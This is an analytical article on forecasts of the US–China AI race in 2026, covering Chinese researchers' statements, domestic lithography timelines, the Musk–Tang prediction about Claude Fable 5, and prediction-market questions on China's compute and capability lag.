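eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that leading Chinese researchers at a January 2026 summit in Beijing put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%. One suggested that even this might be "highly optimistic".

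Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He was more concerned that OpenAI and others could put huge resources into research for the next generation of models, while Chinese labs needed most of their chips to meet daily demand. This explains how people whose models were only months behind could think overtaking so unlikely. Copying a known result lets a developer skip most of the failed experiments it would have to run to take the lead.

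Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might even be widening, because American companies had strong models they had not released. A month later, Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview that the company did not announce until April. This confirms that public releases don't show everything, but one unreleased model is not enough evidence that the gap was growing.

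Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He said the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years (early 2029 to early 2031). Something with a 20% chance "could" also happen, so his statement doesn't necessarily contradict the other speakers. Yao pointed to China's record of rapidly scaling up industries such as electric cars. He also saw electricity and infrastructure as key strengths, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*.

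Yao also set demanding conditions, including better chipmaking, mature software and more business customers for AI. Chinese researchers would also need to take more risks, because they were good at getting the most out of a few chips but had yet to define a new approach to AI. One weakness of the comparison with electric cars is that Chinese carmakers could build as many factories as they wanted, while AI companies depend on chips that China can't yet make in large enough numbers.

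### When China will make its own lithography machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). SMIC uses an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), also mostly from ASML. Forecasts for the 2030s depend heavily on when China can replace both with domestic machines.

"Why America Wins" expected significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its controls badly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin speeding up its own development until the 2030s. The project's members have since revised their views on both points slightly in America's favour. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now expect powerful AI a little sooner than before, while other members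 expect Chinese lithography to take a long time.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) bases its dates on ASML's history in two ways. The first takes the year China started on a technology and adds the time the world's industry needed to develop it. DUV took 30 years, from a research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when China's main lithography company, SMEE, was founded, gives 2032. Later starting points for both the world's industry and China give 2038.

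The second method matches today's Chinese machines to old ASML ones. A Chinese DUV prototype from 2025 resembles ASML's systems of 2007, and ASML and its customers needed another eight to 11 years to reach 7-nanometre production. The same lag would put 7-nanometre production on Chinese machines between 2033 and 2036. For EUV, the two methods give dates from 2037 to 2044.

Low and colleagues present these dates as a starting point for a forecast. China could be faster because it knows which designs worked, can hire former ASML staff and has generous state funding. It could be slower because its suppliers are less experienced and its chipmakers have been reluctant to test inferior domestic machines on production lines.

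| Forecast | Domestic immersion DUV | Domestic EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale 7-nanometre chip production in the mid-2030s | Large-scale chip production in the late 2030s |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of machines in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |

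The UBS forecast comes from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. UBS and Patel predict when the machines will arrive, while Low and colleagues predict when a factory will use them to make advanced chips in large numbers. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines 13 years before its customers used EUV in commercial production.

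Events since June somewhat support the faster forecasts for DUV. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai plans to make about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. China's EUV prototype has not yet produced a chip, and people close to the project told Reuters that commercial production might begin around 2030.

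If Low and colleagues are right, Yao's condition about chipmaking won't be met in time for a Chinese company to lead by 2031. Even the earlier dates would have little effect on the lag before 2029, because memory limits Huawei's output until then and China can still import some DUV machines.

### Musk, Tang and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted on X that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 "probably" in the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long". In *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?*, Shen took this reply to mean that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 before the end of 2026.

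The two predictions are very close, although the press treated the exchange as a clash. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. If a Chinese model matches it after six and a half months, the recent lag, that will be on 24 December and Tang will be right. If it takes seven months, Epoch AI's average since 2023, that will be on 9 January and Musk will be right. Both men in effect predicted that the lag would stay roughly the same. Neither explained his prediction in a way that shows whether he thought compute or algorithms mattered more.

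Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only weeks later, on 16 July, and claimed that it was competitive with Fable 5. Gordon reports that one ranking by Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, put K3 first in the world. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months. Despite its headline, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also mentioned distillation, smuggled chips and the newer American models on the way.

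If K3 had matched Fable 5, the lag would have been five weeks. scaling01 estimated it at four to six months, which would mean K3 was level with American models from early in the year, before Fable 5. K3 therefore does not show that Tang was right. Looking back in December, the Hindustan Times still described Chinese developers as around six months behind and did not declare a winner.

Musk and Tang also never said how they would measure a match. *China's Mythos Moment*, from ChinaTalk, interpreted Tang as meaning a model equal to Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed the White House. A Chinese model could equal Fable 5 on general benchmarks and still fall short of Mythos by that standard.

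### Prediction platforms

Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how far China would lag in training compute, measured by how long a Chinese developer would take to follow with a run of the same size. When the question closed to forecasts in January 2025, the median of the 14 forecasters was 11.6 months, with half of the probability between 6.6 and 16.1 months.

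Epoch AI estimates that xAI passed this threshold with Grok 3, released in February 2025. The forecasters' median would put the first Chinese run of that size in early 2026. No known Chinese run had come close by November 2026, 21 months after Grok 3's release. Pre-training for Kimi K3 took perhaps 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at most a fifth of the threshold. A Chinese company might have kept a larger run secret, but on the public record the forecasters were too optimistic about Chinese compute.

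Chinese developers are years behind in compute. K3 came out 40 months after GPT-4 and took at most about as much compute to pre-train, but it was only four to six months behind the frontier in capability.

In *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained*, Metaculus asked whether, if a Chinese firm trains a frontier model before 2027, a Chinese frontier model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. In late 2024, 22 forecasters put the chance at 54%. They were 99% sure that a Chinese firm would place a large order for domestic chips before 2027, so they thought firms were much more likely to buy such chips than to train a leading model on them. The best candidate is LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that Meituan says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. The answer may depend on whether LongCat counts as a frontier model, since DeepSeek's V5 will probably come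 too late.

In May, two months before K3's release, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave Chinese companies an 8.5% chance of having the best model at the end of 2026 (Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31*). Such bets usually depend on a public ranking on a fixed day, so the price reflects release dates as well as ability. Under those rules, K3's lead in one July ranking would not count if an American company overtook it by December.

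State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* adds two conditions to its own prediction that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard. The leaderboard must measure broad ability, and the lead must last through routine updates. When the page was last updated, no Chinese model had taken and held first place on LMArena's overall leaderboard.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, the AI company Doubleword half-jokingly extrapolated the lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on that date. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, so the prediction almost certainly failed. Extrapolating this way means assuming that whatever shortened the lag will keep doing so until it is gone, but distillation,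 for one, cannot close the gap completely.

Few forecasts cover how far Chinese AI will lag behind American AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate predictions. The topics it lists for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* include AI research, company valuations and data centres, but not China's lag behind the United States.

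### What the forecasters disagree about

Disagreements about supply are the easiest to settle, because better data will show what share of the world's compute China has and when its factories start using domestic lithography machines. With threefold algorithmic progress, the difference between a 15% and a 5% share changes the lag by only about five months.

Forecasters disagree more deeply about how far good methods can make up for a shortage of compute. In May 2026, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and presented two scenarios for 2028 that differ according to American export policy. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it has an interest in tighter controls, but Lin, on the Chinese side, makes much the same point.

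Chan (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, agreed that the controls had slowed Chinese developers in the short term. He doubted that they would stop China in the long run, partly because they had pushed it to build its own chip industry. Alvin Wang Graylin gives a similar assessment in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. He thinks Chinese labs have learned to manage the scarcity of compute.

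Chan and Graylin may be right that Chinese AI will keep improving, but it could improve without catching up. Yao's hope for a new approach to AI is the main argument here that ideas could put China ahead. It is also the hardest to assess, since nobody can estimate the odds of a discovery that hasn't been described. The optimists' arguments about electricity and manufacturing are easier to judge, and are strongest for the 2030s, when cheap power could run large numbers of domestic chips if China can make them.

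Some forecasters also judge the race by how widely AI is used. Chan told the committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to general AI mattered, but that Chinese policymakers cared more about cheap models, wide adoption and robots. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future considered it unlikely that China would sustainably surpass the United States by 2030, and expected the spread of AI through the economy to matter more than invention. By that standard, China could win with a model six months behind the frontier.

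In *AI 2027*, a six-month lag could be decisive. Dean's supplement assumes that AI makes AI research ten times as fast in the second quarter of 2027. At that speed, a three-month lag equals 30 months of progress at the ordinary pace.
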